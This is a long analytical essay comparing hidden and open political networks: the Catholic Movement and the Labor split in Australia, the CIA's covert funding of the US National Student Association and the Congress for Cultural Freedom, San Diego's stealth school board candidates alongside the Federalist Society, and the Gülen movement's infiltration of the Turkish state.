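The breakaway party, which became the Democratic Labor Party (DLP) in 1957, hurt Labor through Australia's voting system. Voters rank every candidate, and when the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, each of those ballots passes to the voter's next choice. The DLP told its supporters to rank the conservative parties above Labor, and most did. It aimed to keep Labor out of office until Labor changed its policies. In 1961 and 1969, Labor won a majority of votes nationwide once preferences were counted between the two main sides,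 but DLP preferences in particular districts kept it just short of government.

Labor lost power in 1949 and lost two more elections before the split, so the split cannot account for all of the party's 23 years in opposition. But those two defeats were close, and the split then gave the Liberal prime minister, Robert Menzies, political dominance, according to The Conversation's *Australian politics explainer the Labor Party split*. Labor did not govern Victoria again until 1982. It was out of office in Queensland from 1957 to 1989, though Costar and Strangio consider the Queensland split only loosely connected with the Movement.

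Catholics who had taken no part in the Movement also suffered. The DLP ranked moderate Catholics who stood for Labor below the Liberals. Easson reports that sermons denouncing Labor drove Arthur Calwell, a future party leader, and Joe Riordan, a future minister, to worship in other parishes, though Henderson dismissed these stories as hearsay. Attacks also came from the Movement's opponents. A contributor to Australian Book Review's *B.A. Santamaria*, who grew up as a neighbour of Mannix, had never met sectarian feeling until the crisis. She recalls the racist tone of *The Black Hand of Santamaria*, a communist pamphlet that played on his Italian name.

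The Church was divided over the Movement. In Melbourne, Mannix supported Santamaria, and before the 1958 election he announced that every communist in Australia hoped for a Labor victory. In Sydney, Cardinal Norman Gilroy and Bishop James Carroll wanted Movement supporters to stay in the Labor Party and argue their case there. Gilroy took the dispute to Rome, which ruled in 1957 that the Movement must give up "all direct and indirect action on unions or political parties". Santamaria then founded the National Civic Council, which had no formal link to the Church, and continued his work there. Duncan writes that Santamaria had repeatedly invoked the bishops' authority to demand obedience, but once he began to lose their support, he maintained that the Movement had always been an independent body of laymen.

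### Could the Groups have won alone?

The Movement's defenders reasonably point first to the communists, who did have a hold on the unions and were themselves working in disciplined cells. According to Easson, the Church first became involved in Labor's affairs because moderate union leaders and politicians asked for help. Secrecy was meant to avoid provoking Protestant unionists as well as to preserve surprise. They might have turned against an openly Catholic campaign, as a Catholic-based party had provoked a sectarian outburst in 1920.

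This defence works much better for the union elections than for what came later. The members whom the Movement deceived in preselection ballots were mostly not communists. Many communist-led unions did not belong to the Labor Party, as Gietzelt points out, so the contest for the party's federal executive was largely with other Labor people.

It is harder to say whether the open Groups could have beaten the communists without a secret partner. They had capable leaders from outside the Movement, such as Lloyd Ross of the railways union and Laurie Short, who took the ironworkers' union from the communists after his rival's declared victory was ruled invalid. The Cold War was also turning opinion in their favour, and some communist officials damaged their own standing with reckless strikes. But Short had the Movement as an ally, and the Groups needed people to attend union meetings and get out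 the vote. The Church supplied organisers, money and parish lists that the Groups would have struggled to replace.

But the Groups needed that help more than they needed it to be secret. If the Catholic volunteers had worked openly, the Groups would probably have won many of the same unions more slowly, and lost a few where sectarian feeling was strong. They would also have been easier to defend in 1955. In a speech that leaked in 1954, Santamaria warned his followers that Ross and Short, both non-Catholics, might prove unreliable. J. D. Keenahan, who had recently resigned as president of the New South Wales Groups, already thought the organisation had got out of hand. The Hobart conference then abolished the Groups and ended the Movement's power in the party, and communist influence returned in many unions.

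### Dividing the blame

Historians disagree about who broke the party. Henderson blames Evatt, whom he has called mad. Murray also wrote harshly of Evatt, but held that the split was unnecessary and that the chief actors lacked the will to prevent it. Corcoran complains that Murray relied on DLP sources and on newspapers that had carried almost nothing about the Movement before 1954. For example, Murray found no evidence that the Movement had taken an organised part in preselections, a finding the 1952 instructions plainly contradict. Duncan holds Santamaria and Mannix responsible, saying they refused to listen when Catholic thinkers warned the Church against trying to control political parties. The Conversation blames Santamaria's zeal, Evatt's intemperance and union bosses who wanted to control Labor's politicians even if it meant losing elections.

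The verdict of shared blame seems the most convincing, because the Movement was active in several states with very different results. Eureka Street's *Split personalities* notes that two Labor leaders in South Australia imposed a power-sharing consensus and avoided a real split, while Victoria had strong personalities and no one to bring them together. The Movement's secrecy caused distrust everywhere, but it took Evatt's attack and the Victorian boycott to split the party in two. In New South Wales, where the bishops urged Catholics to stay in the party and the Labor premier, Joseph Cahill, worked to hold his branch together, Labor remained in government until 1965.

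## The CIA's secret funding of student and cultural groups, exposed in 1967

From 1950 to 1967 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly funded the work of private American organisations that opposed communism abroad. Unlike Militant and the Movement, which had hidden the existence of an organisation, these groups held public congresses, published magazines and elected officers. They hid only the source of their money, and most of their own members did not know about the CIA funding.

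Two of the best-known groups the CIA secretly funded were the US National Student Association, a federation of college student governments founded in 1947, and the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which held conferences for writers and scholars and published literary journals such as *Encounter*. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) tells their story from the agency's files and about three dozen interviews. Warner was a CIA staff historian, and the agency released his study in 2025 with many passages removed. He dedicated it to the man who ran the Congress, so his kinder judgements should be read with some care, but his admissions that reflect badly on the agency are good evidence.

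### How the money travelled

In 1950 the Student Association needed fares for a delegation to a communist-run student congress in Prague. A friend from Harvard and two other men drove Fred Houghteling, the Student Association's executive secretary, to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin. They told him that "the government" would pay, but that the money would seem to come from two wealthy philanthropists. A few weeks later Houghteling went to Chicago to formally ask the two donors for the money, taking a colleague who thought the request was real. The sum was reportedly $10,000 to $12,000.

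The CIA was copying Moscow, which had been running front groups for writers, students and trade unionists since the 1920s. CIA officers thought that foreign students would sooner believe an American student than an American official. They also preferred to support the non-communist left, because they considered it the best barrier to communism in Europe and Asia. In 1961 Cord Meyer, who ran these programmes, told a State Department colleague that there was no politically or legally acceptable way to fund them openly.

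A group could attribute a few thousand dollars to a rich donor, but not a permanent budget, so the CIA set up dummy foundations and persuaded real ones to pass its money on. The dummies had names and addresses but no money except what the agency gave them. A dummy would make a gift to a real foundation, which would then grant about the same amount to the intended group. Warner cites the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of 1975–76 into the intelligence agencies, which examined 700 grants of over $10,000 made from 1963 to 1966 by 164 foundations other than Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the 700 involved CIA money, as did nearly half of the foundations' grants for international activities.

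The CIA's grants were small by its own standards but large for the groups that received them. The Congress began as a single conference in West Berlin in June 1950, for which the CIA approved $50,000. By 1953 the CIA division responsible had a yearly budget of more than $28 million. Over $2.3 million of that went to cultural, labour and voluntary projects, and much of the rest went to bodies such as the one behind Radio Free Europe. The Spectator (1967) reported that a single CIA foundation gave the Student Association about $292,000 in 1965. CIA money made up most of the association's budget.

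### Members who did not know

CIA officers called people who knew about the money "witting". In the Student Association, these were normally the president and the international affairs vice president, whom the agency briefed each year after their election. According to The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy*, the agency asked them to sign security agreements under which disclosure could bring up to 20 years in prison. Some former student officers went to work for the agency or its foundations and then dealt with their successors. Michael Josselson, the Congress's administrative secretary, was a CIA officer, but apparently only one of the seven members of its first executive committee knew of the agency's role. The novelist Arthur Koestler read the Congress's manifesto to 15,000 Berliners without knowing who had paid for the event.

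The foundations deceived these colleagues as well as the Soviet Union. A 1966 CIA study recommended using real foundations as cover, according to a Church Committee passage reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site. According to the study, they worked especially well for democratic membership organisations, which "need to assure their own unwitting members" that their income was respectable and private.

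Members who do not know who funds their organisation lend it their names without being able to object, resign or vote to refuse the money. The same problem arose in 2026 with OpenAI's child-safety coalition. In the Student Association, the secrecy also made ordinary work confusing. The international staff could afford world travel and overseas representatives while the domestic programmes were short of cash, and the vice president had to keep inventing reasons why the same generous foundations would not pay for both. Michael Wood, who became the association's fundraiser in 1965, could not understand why his superiors would not let him take full charge of raising funds.

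### Patman and the tax files

Tax paperwork exposed the network. In 1957 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a form for tax-exempt foundations with a confidential part listing donors and a public part listing grants. Accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and IRS clerks often failed to notice. Files in IRS offices around the country soon showed money entering and leaving the CIA's conduits. The agency's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, warned in 1962 that someone would find the network, but the officers responsible for its cover thought he was exaggerating.

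Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, discovered part of the CIA's secret funding in 1964 while investigating foundations that abused their tax exemption. According to the CIA history, the IRS told him in confidence that the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a real foundation, had passed money for the agency. The CIA had kept using the fund for two years after learning that it was under investigation for tax fraud. An officer visited Patman, answered all but one of his questions and promised more information, which Patman never received. On 31 August he announced the connection in open session and named eight other foundations that had given money to the Kaplan Fund.

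CIA and IRS officials persuaded Patman to say no more in public, but the news services already had the story. A *New York Times* editorial that week objected to the government "operating behind a mask" in cultural life. The agency stopped using the eight foundations, and many of its officers hoped the trouble would pass. One admitted years later that they could have got out sooner but had not wanted to, because "we loved what we were doing".

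Further articles appeared in 1966 in the *New York Times* and *The Nation*. *The Nation* relied on Group Research, a body sponsored by union leaders who had set out to investigate right-wing foundations. That October an internal CIA study concluded that public files held far more damaging material than anyone had realised. CIA grants were easy to spot because they were unusually large and fell in a field where few other foundations were active, and finding one led to others. The agency told neither Congress nor the president's intelligence advisers that a collapse was likely.

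### The fundraiser's memo

Philip Sherburne, who became the Student Association's president in 1965, had privately decided to end its link with the CIA and was looking for other funding. In March 1966 Wood threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility. Over lunch, Sherburne broke his security oath to explain why Wood could not have it.

Wood lost his job that September, and in the autumn he took a 50-page memo to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine. *Ramparts* presented him as a man of conscience who wanted to force the association to break with the CIA. Warner thinks he was probably taking revenge on the people who had fired him. *The Harvard Crimson* reported that his superiors had considered him incompetent but had delayed firing him to protect his draft deferment.

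His motives mattered less because reporters could check his account against the tax files. They found, for example, that the Rabb Foundation had given the association $6,000 in 1964 to clear a debt and had received the same amount that year from one of Patman's eight foundations. *Ramparts* also hired three Harvard students, who traced payments of up to $80,000 a year to the association through a Boston foundation.

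Eugene Groves, Sherburne's successor, heard about the investigation on New Year's Day 1967. He and Sherburne begged Wood to withdraw his story, partly because the association had an exchange student in communist Poland who might be in danger. On 13 February a *New York Times* reporter saw the advertisement that *Ramparts* had booked in the next day's paper and telephoned Groves, who confirmed that the association had taken CIA money since the early 1950s. Within a week, reporters following the same leads had exposed dozens of other organisations.

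### The Katzenbach rule

President Johnson gave the matter to a committee of three: Nicholas Katzenbach of the State Department, John Gardner, the health and education secretary, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. On 29 March he accepted their rule that no federal agency should give "covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations. He set a deadline of 31 December 1967, although his aide Cater warned him in a memo that Radio Free Europe and some others might need longer. Helms signed the report and agreed that most of the payments should stop, but according to a note attached to Katzenbach's memorandum to Johnson, Helms was deeply concerned about announcing a categorical ban.

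The government seems to have taken the rule seriously. The White House committee that approved covert operations made the CIA submit every project that the rule could cover "under the widest interpretation", according to a memorandum by the committee's secretary, Jessup. But the rule applied only to American organisations, so the CIA could still pay foreign ones in secret.

Few if any careers at the agency suffered, while the damage outside it varied. Josselson resigned from the Congress, and the poet Stephen Spender and the critic Frank Kermode, who said they had been misled about the money, left *Encounter*. The Congress changed its name to the International Association for Cultural Freedom, relied on Ford Foundation grants and closed in 1979. The CIA history claims that none of its prominent figures was seriously harmed, and names Spender, the French philosopher Raymond Aron and the historian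 Arthur Schlesinger among those whose reputations for independence survived.

That is probably true of people who were already famous. Former student officers had much less reputation to protect them. "The few who knew prostituted us all," said Robert Beyers, who had handled the association's publicity in 1954 and 1955. The secret had also hurt the association's fundraising before it came out, since Sherburne later testified that some possible donors had heard rumours about the CIA and stayed away. He had nevertheless raised about $300,000 in new money by late 1966, enough for the association to survive without the agency, so the officers caught in the scandal were already trying to end the CIA relationship.

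### Would they have said it anyway?

Those who had taken the money replied that it had not changed what they said. Dennis Shaul, the association's president in 1962–63, admitted receiving CIA funds but denied that the agency had made policy, according to the San Gabriel Valley Tribune's *Ex-Pomona Student Revealed CIA Aid*. Former student leaders joked about who had co-opted whom. Helms told a House committee that the CIA had handed over the money without trying to guide its use.

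A good deal of evidence supports this. The association backed black students' sit-ins against segregation and helped to found the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee, a major civil rights organisation. In 1965, while the CIA was still funding it, its congress criticised the escalation of the Vietnam War. The men who gathered in Berlin had been attacking Stalin for years at their own expense. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus*, which is critical of the agency, accepts that it promoted and manipulated existing views on the left rather than inventing them. The historian Walter Laqueur, who had worked with the Congress, thought the Congress would probably have had less freedom under the big private foundations.

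Helms's version was false. Warner writes that CIA officers and their agents had "substantial but clandestine influence" over the groups he studied, and that the agency steered the Student Association towards active anti-communism abroad through its money and agents. In 1950 the CIA refused to support the Congress unless it removed Melvin Lasky, the journalist who had done most to organise the Berlin meeting, because his job with the American occupation authorities made official involvement too obvious. In 1952 agency officers briefed the philosopher Sidney Hook on their interest and discussed how to keep the Congress's American branch out of controversy. Wood had a grudge, so his evidence is weaker than Warner's, but he also alleged, in the 1967 press report *C.I.A. Role Traced in Student Group*, that a condition in one of the association's Vietnam resolutions had satisfied agency lobbyists.

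The money could also distort a debate in which every speaker was sincere, because the CIA chose which of them could afford offices, magazines and air fares. Critics on the right and left who agreed on little else both objected to the effect on student politics. Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative group that had fought the association's leaders, argued that subsidising an organisation's foreign work inevitably strengthened its politics at home. Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross, writing from the New Left, complained that the association had let radicals win small victories while an inner circle kept control.

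Even a group that the money had not influenced would have struggled to prove it. An American student's defence of his country carried weight abroad because the government did not seem to be paying him. Once his listeners knew that it might have been, they could not tell which of his opinions he would have held anyway. Assurances from the groups' officers did not help much, because the officers who now said the money came without conditions had spent years hiding it from their colleagues. The suspicion spread to groups that had never taken CIA money. The Katzenbach committee itself said that covert funding had raised "foreign doubts about the independence" of private American organisations, and the Soviet Union immediately used the story in its propaganda, according to the National Archives.

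### An open replacement

The Katzenbach committee also recommended a way to give public money openly to private groups working abroad. Johnson asked his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to work out the details, but Rusk's committee lacked direction, and its report of May 1968 had no effect. Warner writes that the committee had trouble deciding which American political views deserved public support. The CIA had never had to answer that question in public. One member of Congress introduced a bill to create an agency that would fund such groups openly, but warned in *Encouraging Private Participation in International Activities* that good intentions would not protect voluntary groups if the government regarded them as "vehicles" for its foreign policy.

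In 1983 Congress and the Reagan administration created the National Endowment for Democracy, a private nonprofit that gets most of its money from an annual congressional grant and funds parties, unions, newspapers and civic groups abroad. Allen Weinstein, who helped found it, told the *Washington Post* in 1991 that the CIA had done much of the same work covertly 25 years earlier.

Open funding solved the problem of unwitting members, because anyone in a group that takes the endowment's money can find out and argue about it. The group's officers do not have to swear an oath to deceive their colleagues. The endowment withholds some recipients' names where publication would endanger them, but those recipients know who is funding them.

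Open funding did not make the National Endowment for Democracy's money neutral or its recipients independent. The endowment has to choose whom to support, and hostile governments still treat its grantees as American agents. Russia banned the endowment in 2015 as an "undesirable" organisation. Its funding also depends on whoever controls the federal budget. When the Trump administration withheld its money in early 2025, the endowment had to suspend grants and sue the government to get the money released.

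## Stealth candidates and the Federalist Society: a hidden and an open conservative network

In November 1990, conservative Christian activists ran candidates for nearly 90 minor public offices in San Diego County, California, and won about two-thirds of them. Many of the winners had barely campaigned in public, and their opponents called them stealth candidates. The Federalist Society, which a few law students founded in 1982, also wanted more conservatives in positions of power, but it mainly held public debates under its own name. The stealth campaigns lasted only a few years before their best-known advocate disowned them. The Society still exists, and lawyers from its network form much of the conservative majority on the Supreme Court.

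### Church parking lots

Steve Baldwin, a property manager who had lost a race for the state legislature in 1988, organised the San Diego slate. The Los Angeles Times' *Cox, Baldwin Poles Apart in Ideology* (1992) describes how anti-abortion, pro-gun and other conservative groups promoted the slate to churches and to their own members. They chose offices such as school board seats, which attract few reporters. Some candidates skipped public forums or played down their religious convictions when they spoke outside churches.

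Cheryl Jones, a former Christian school teacher, won a school board seat in La Mesa by more than 6,000 votes, defeating an incumbent who had volunteered in the district for 19 years. Jones spoke to one church group and gave a few short interviews. Anti-abortion groups did the rest of the campaigning, leaving lists of approved candidates in 500 church parking lots and telephoning voters from church directories. These details come from a hostile opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *How Christian Right Got on Boards* (1992), which also gives her defence. Jones said she had no hidden agenda and would have answered questions about her views if anyone had asked. She had declined candidate forums because the parent-teacher association ran them and she disagreed with its politics.

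Jones had a point, since the local papers gave most school board candidates a paragraph or two. She also denied nothing, unlike Militant's editors. But the organisers chose who would hear from them, and voters who did not attend those churches had little reason to think there was anything to ask about.

Ralph Reed, executive director of the Christian Coalition, made the tactic notorious. The Coalition was a national group formed in 1989 from the remnants of the television preacher Pat Robertson's presidential campaign. "I want to be invisible," Reed told a Virginia newspaper in 1991, in an interview quoted by Religion News Service. He added that he did guerrilla warfare, painted his face and travelled at night, and that his opponents would not know it was over until they were in a body bag. The remarks do not show that he directed Baldwin's slate, but opponents around the country quoted them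 for years as a national leader's own description of the strategy.

### The opposition organises

Two local groups formed in response to the 1990 results: the Mainstream Voters Project and the Community Coalition Network, an alliance of teachers, parents and clergy. People For the American Way, a national liberal group, helped publicise who was backing the candidates. Teachers' unions in several districts endorsed school board candidates for the first time. By October 1992 almost all the candidates had submitted ballot statements and attended forums, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Religious Right, Foes Vie in School Races* (1992).

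That November, only 10 of the 30 candidates endorsed by the local *Christian Times* won their races. Rita Collier of the Mainstream Voters Project told the Los Angeles Times (*Religious Right Captures Majority on Vista Board*, 1992) that moderates usually won if candidates were more open and voters took an interest in them. People For the American Way calculated that the success rate of Christian-backed candidates in the county had fallen from two-thirds to one-third, and claimed some of the credit. It told Education Week (1992) that such candidates had won at least 40% of their races in other areas.

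The group had an interest in that explanation. Anger at incumbents had also helped the challengers in 1990, and 1992 was a presidential election year. The 1990 figure is uncertain too, because Reason's *Onward, Christian Soldiers?* puts the success rate of the Coalition's low-profile school board candidates that year at about 40%. Still, stealth worked as a way of winning seats at least once, and the drop fits what both sides seem to have believed, that these candidates did better when fewer people knew their views.

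The conservatives complained of anti-Christian bigotry. Dan Van Tieghem, a candidate for the state legislature, said that he and others had been open about their allegiances and that liberals were the ones hiding their support from abortion-rights groups. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition Targets Christian Fundamentalists for Election Defeats* also reports that the Community Coalition Network demanded that candidates on all sides name their backers. The Network's own flyers were fairly crude and listed some religious conservatives as "unacceptable". A founder of the Mainstream Voters Project admitted that several candidates had taken any endorsement they could get and might not carry out the endorsers' agenda.

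In New York City the accusation of stealth was mostly wrong. Before the 1993 school board elections, People For the American Way warned that the Christian Coalition was working there under a "cloak of secrecy", and said nobody had exposed the operation until February. But the *Daily News* had described the Coalition's plans on 3 January and interviewed its officials. *Reason* magazine found that the Coalition had done little more than distribute voter guides, and that local anger over a sex education programme had produced most of the conservative candidates.

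### Vista

Religious conservatives won a school board majority in Vista, a conservative city of 76,000 in the north of the county. Deidre Holliday, an anti-abortion activist, had won a seat in 1990 after campaigning largely in churches. In 1992 John Tyndall and Joyce Lee joined her on the five-member board. By then their views were easier to discover, because Tyndall worked as an accountant for the Institute for Creation Research and Lee openly favoured teaching the biblical account of creation alongside evolution.

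In August 1993 the board voted 3 to 2 for a policy that science teachers should present evidence against "any theory in science", Education Week reported in *New Tactic Used To Push Teaching Creation Theory* (1993). Holliday scoffed at the rumour that the majority was trying to sneak creationism into classrooms. Tom Conry, president of the teachers' union, said of Tyndall, "I know where he stands", and did not accuse him of hiding anything (Los Angeles Times, *Vista Board OKs Teaching of Creationism*).

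The majority also turned down a $400,000 state grant for free breakfasts, adopted an abstinence-based sex education course that critics considered religious, and cut the number of school bus stops from 600 to 200. Hundreds of angry parents attended meetings, some running past two in the morning. Barbara Donovan, a Republican homemaker, led a campaign to recall the majority. Its volunteers needed 9,151 valid signatures and gathered more than 12,000. In November 1994 voters removed Tyndall and Lee and rejected the religious conservative running for the seat Holliday had given up. Tyndall blamed the teachers' union, national liberal groups and the press. Donovan thought the majority had won only because voters "were asleep at the wheel", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Vision for Vista Schools* (1995).

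In the recall, Vista's voters were reacting mainly to what the board had done openly rather than to stealth, much as Labour members turned against Militant after Liverpool. Christian-right candidates won school board majorities in several other parts of California that same month. Concealment probably did its damage indirectly. Reason argues that candidates who win by stealth cannot claim a mandate for something like creationism and have not built the alliances they need to be re-elected. This argument applies better to Holliday than to the two who joined her in 1992.

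### Reed changes course

Some Republicans thought President George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election partly because he had looked like a prisoner of the religious right. After the loss, Reed announced that "this stealth thing is bad for the movement". Time's *Fighting For God and the Right Wing* reports that he then opened a Washington lobbying office, sought Catholic and Jewish allies and publicized the Coalition's role in the New York elections. In summer 1993, he argued in the journal *Policy Review* that religious conservatives had focused too much on abortion and homosexuality and should also talk about taxes, crime and health care.

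His stated objection was that stealth hurt the movement, not that it had misled voters. Martin Mawyer, who ran another Christian group, called the new approach short-sighted and apparently unprincipled, and many Coalition members had little interest in tax policy. The Coalition's fundraising letters still focused on abortion, school prayer and homosexuality, and Robertson wrote in one that America had become an "anti-Christian pagan nation". Someone who heard Reed discuss capital gains tax might not have guessed that the letters came from the same organisation. But the Coalition was now campaigning under its own name, and it grew. *The Kingdom and the Clout Of Ralph Reed*, a later profile in The Christian Science Monitor, credited it with "unprecedented power at all levels of politics".

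### A debating society with alumni

The Federalist Society's founders, including Steven Calabresi, David McIntosh and Lee Liberman Otis, considered American law schools hostile to conservatives. From the start, they published their principles that the state exists to preserve freedom, that the separation of powers is central to the Constitution, and that judges should say what the law is, not what it should be. The Society became best known for promoting originalism, the theory that judges should interpret the Constitution according to its original meaning.

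The Society does not lobby, endorse candidates or file briefs in court, though its members do all three. The political scientist Steven Teles, who studied its internal papers for his 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, called this "boundary maintenance". The Society arranged debates and helped members meet, and left it to them to act on their beliefs. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, summarises its account of the wider movement as one of trial and error rather than a grand strategy.

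The Federalist Society included opponents in its debates. Liberal law professors such as Laurence Tribe and Cass Sunstein spoke at its national conferences, and the programmes named every speaker. Teles thought debating opponents made the Society attractive to outsiders, moderated its factional quarrels and kept its members' ideas from going stale. Ed Whelan, a conservative lawyer who has spoken at more than 200 Society events, quotes Teles approvingly in his newsletter, Confirmation Tales.

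A student might join a Federalist Society chapter for the debates, help run it, meet a judge at a conference and later clerk for that judge. The clerkship could lead to a Justice Department post and eventually a judgeship. AI policy fellowships later used some of the same methods, but the Society had decades to build its network. By the time of Hollis-Brusky's *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (2015), it had more than 40,000 members and affiliates, and its 200 student chapters were holding about 1,000 events a year. Federal judges made up 13% of the speakers at its national meetings from 1982 to 2011, and executive branch officials another 10%.

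The founders were open about the network's purpose. Calabresi told Hollis-Brusky that he wanted "a network of alumni who have been shaped in a particular way", and that those who entered government tended to move policy in a libertarian and conservative direction. Another early member recalled the founders saying it was crucial to give young conservatives credentials and build an alternative elite. Hollis-Brusky calls the result a political epistemic network, meaning a group of connected experts who share beliefs about politically contested questions and work to turn those beliefs into policy.

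*It's the Network* (Hollis-Brusky, 2013) examined 12 Supreme Court cases on federalism and the separation of powers to measure the Federalist Society's influence. Members' ideas were most likely to appear in the Court's opinions when the Court moved furthest from its established doctrine. The network supplied arguments that sympathetic justices could use, and Republican presidents appointed many of the justices. Hollis-Brusky does not claim that the network changed justices' votes.

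Critics often attribute members' actions to the Society, and Whelan complains that this is almost always unfair. But the distinction between the Society and its members is also convenient for the Society. Hollis-Brusky observes that the executive office takes no credit for members' achievements, while the founders do not disclaim them. An organisation that trains people to change the law can reasonably expect questions about the changes those people make, even if it never tells them what to do.

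### Openness and its limits

The Society was open about its ideas but kept its members' names private. In July 2005 this caused trouble for John Roberts, President George W. Bush's nominee to the Supreme Court. According to Democracy Now!'s *John Roberts' Membership in Federalist Society Revealed* (2005), the White House said he had never been a member and persuaded several news organisations to retract reports that he had been. A few days later the *Washington Post* found him listed in the Society's 1997–98 leadership directory as one of 19 members of its Washington chapter's steering committee.

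Roberts declined to explain the listing, and the White House said he did not remember belonging. This may well have been true. The Society's president, Eugene Meyer, said that steering committee members only agreed to keep their law firms informed of its activities, and Roberts had apparently never paid the $50 annual fee. The Senate confirmed him as chief justice that September, but the retractions had made a minor fact look like a secret. Alfred Ross, a critic who had helped draw attention to the listing, did not think the Society itself was hiding its purpose. "It's not a secret conspiracy," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *A judicial think tank* (2005). He said the Society's views were public but people had not paid attention to them.

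In January 2020 the federal judiciary's ethics committee, the Committee on Codes of Conduct, circulated a draft of *Advisory Opinion No. 117* (2020), which advised judges not to belong to the Federalist Society or its liberal counterpart, the American Constitution Society. Judges could still speak at both groups' events. The committee said it was not suggesting that either group acted improperly, but it was concerned that membership could make judges look partial and weaken public trust in them. It considered the American Bar Association's advocacy "neutral" and would have let judges remain in that group's judicial division, a distinction that many conservatives found absurd.

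Senate Democrats supported the draft, citing the Society's "vast influence" over Republican judicial selection (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, *Senate Democrats Back Stronger Ethics Guidance for Judges*, 2020). More than 200 federal judges wrote to oppose it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The committee dropped the proposal in July and left the decision to individual judges. Much of the backlash against the Society was a response to its success, and publishing a membership list would not have prevented it.

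Leonard Leo attracted more criticism for secrecy than the Society itself did. While he was its executive vice president, he took leave to help the White House with Roberts's nomination, and he later played a key role in Neil Gorsuch's. He also built a separate set of political nonprofits that did not have to name their donors. In 2021 the Chicago businessman Barre Seid gave one of them, the Marble Freedom Trust, shares worth about $1.6 billion, and the public learned of the gift only from press reports the following year. The money did not go to the Society, but Leo was by then co-chairman of its board, so critics could hardly be expected to treat the Society and his nonprofits as entirely separate.

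In May 2025, a day after a federal trade court ruled against his tariffs, Donald Trump attacked the Society, which had helped to shape his judicial appointments. He complained that it had given him bad advice on nominations and called Leo a "sleazebag". One of the three judges on the panel was his own appointee. Trump objected to some of his appointees ruling against him, but an originalist could regard those rulings as evidence that the judges meant what they had said about limited government.

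### Why the comparison is uneven

The Society's history suggests that a network can place many people in office without hiding its purpose, and that openness helps it recruit and answer critics. It does not show that Baldwin's candidates would have done as well by copying it, because the two groups worked in different circumstances. Conservative foundations supported the legal movement for decades, and the Society's founders came from elite law schools, where they could meet future judges, while the San Diego activists had church directories and a two-year election cycle.

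The two networks also needed approval from different people. The Society's members had to impress judges and Republican presidents, many of whom already shared their views, so being open about those views often helped their careers. School board candidates had to win over a wider public that might vote against creationism if it knew the issue was at stake. The change in San Diego between 1990 and 1992 is therefore a somewhat better guide than the Society is to how openness affects an unpopular cause, although a presidential election and a newly organised opposition make that effect harder to isolate.

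The two networks also filled different offices. Federal judges serve for life, so critics of the Society could not remove the judges it had helped to place, whereas Vista's voters removed their school board majority in two years.

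## The Gülen movement inside the Turkish state

The Gülen movement is a Turkish religious and educational network. Over several decades, its followers took posts in the police, judiciary and army, often hiding their allegiance. Turkey's government blames the movement for a coup attempt in July 2016 in which more than 250 people died. Since then, the state has suspended or dismissed over 160,000 public employees.

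This is an extreme case of hidden placement in a civil service. It has little in common with lawful advocacy, which tries to persuade officials and leaves them free to refuse, or with a group openly helping its members find government jobs. Turkish prosecutors accuse Gülen's followers of obeying a hierarchy outside the state while using the state's powers to arrest and prosecute people. They also accuse the followers of stealing exam papers, fabricating evidence and finally turning the army's weapons on parliament.

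### Mentors and code names

Fethullah Gülen, a mosque preacher, began gathering young followers in the 1960s. His movement housed students and ran schools and private tutoring centres. It later added newspapers, health businesses and a bank, Bank Asya. These institutions operated legally, and most Turks saw the movement as a religious group.

Some people suspected early on that the movement wanted more. Blattman, in *The master class on stealthily taking over a state*, quotes a *New Yorker* report on a taped sermon from the late 1990s in which Gülen told followers to "create an image like you are men of law" so that they could rise to more important places. Prosecutors charged him in 1999 with founding and leading a terrorist organisation. By then he was living in Pennsylvania, where he stayed until his death in 2024. Turkey's highest criminal appeal court, the Court of Cassation, acquitted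 him in 2008, though by then the movement was allied with the government and had many followers in the judiciary.

Former members described the recruitment in statements in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). One, A.B., who had supervised student houses in Çorum province, said that the leaders of the student network looked for talented pupils, trained them and tried to place them in the army, the police and other important institutions. Using the code name Hamit, he mentored two pupils at a military high school. He telephoned a pupil from a landline, met him at a house the movement had chosen and taught him its ideas. He also told the pupil to pray in secret, stay away from Friday prayers at the mosque and never reveal that he belonged to the movement.

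Another former member, Y.B., said that in 2015 and 2016 he was responsible for eleven judges and prosecutors in Konya province. He was in touch with the people who looked after other groups of judges, but did not know the judges in those groups.

These witnesses were suspects who hoped for shorter sentences in return for information, so they had a reason to say what the police wanted to hear. But they did not always help the prosecution. A third man, B.A., thought the movement had passed him over for a post because he smoked and had a girlfriend, a detail that a prosecutor seems unlikely to have invented.

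It is widely accepted that the movement had a large hidden presence in the state. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that it had tens of thousands of members in the bureaucracy and adds that "no one was sure who they were" (*The Good, the Bad, and the Gülenists*). The movement's purpose is more disputed. Turkey's Constitutional Court concluded in August 2016 that it aimed to take over the state, but this was less than three weeks after the coup attempt, in a judgment that removed two of the court's own members for links to the movement.

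The evidence for the leaked exams is weaker than the evidence for the mentoring. Prosecutors say the movement stole questions from university and civil service entrance exams and gave them to its candidates. The Constitutional Court noted that this allegation had led to many investigations. A.B., who had guided pupils towards police and army careers, said he had never seen it happen, although he thought the man above him would have known more.

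### An alliance against the army

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) came to power in 2002. The army, which saw itself as the guardian of a secular state, had forced out an Islamist-led government five years earlier. *The roots of Gulenist power in Turkey* (2016) describes an alliance between Erdoğan and the Gülen movement. Erdoğan held political power, the movement's followers established themselves in the police, prosecutors' offices and courts, and both sides wanted the army under civilian control.

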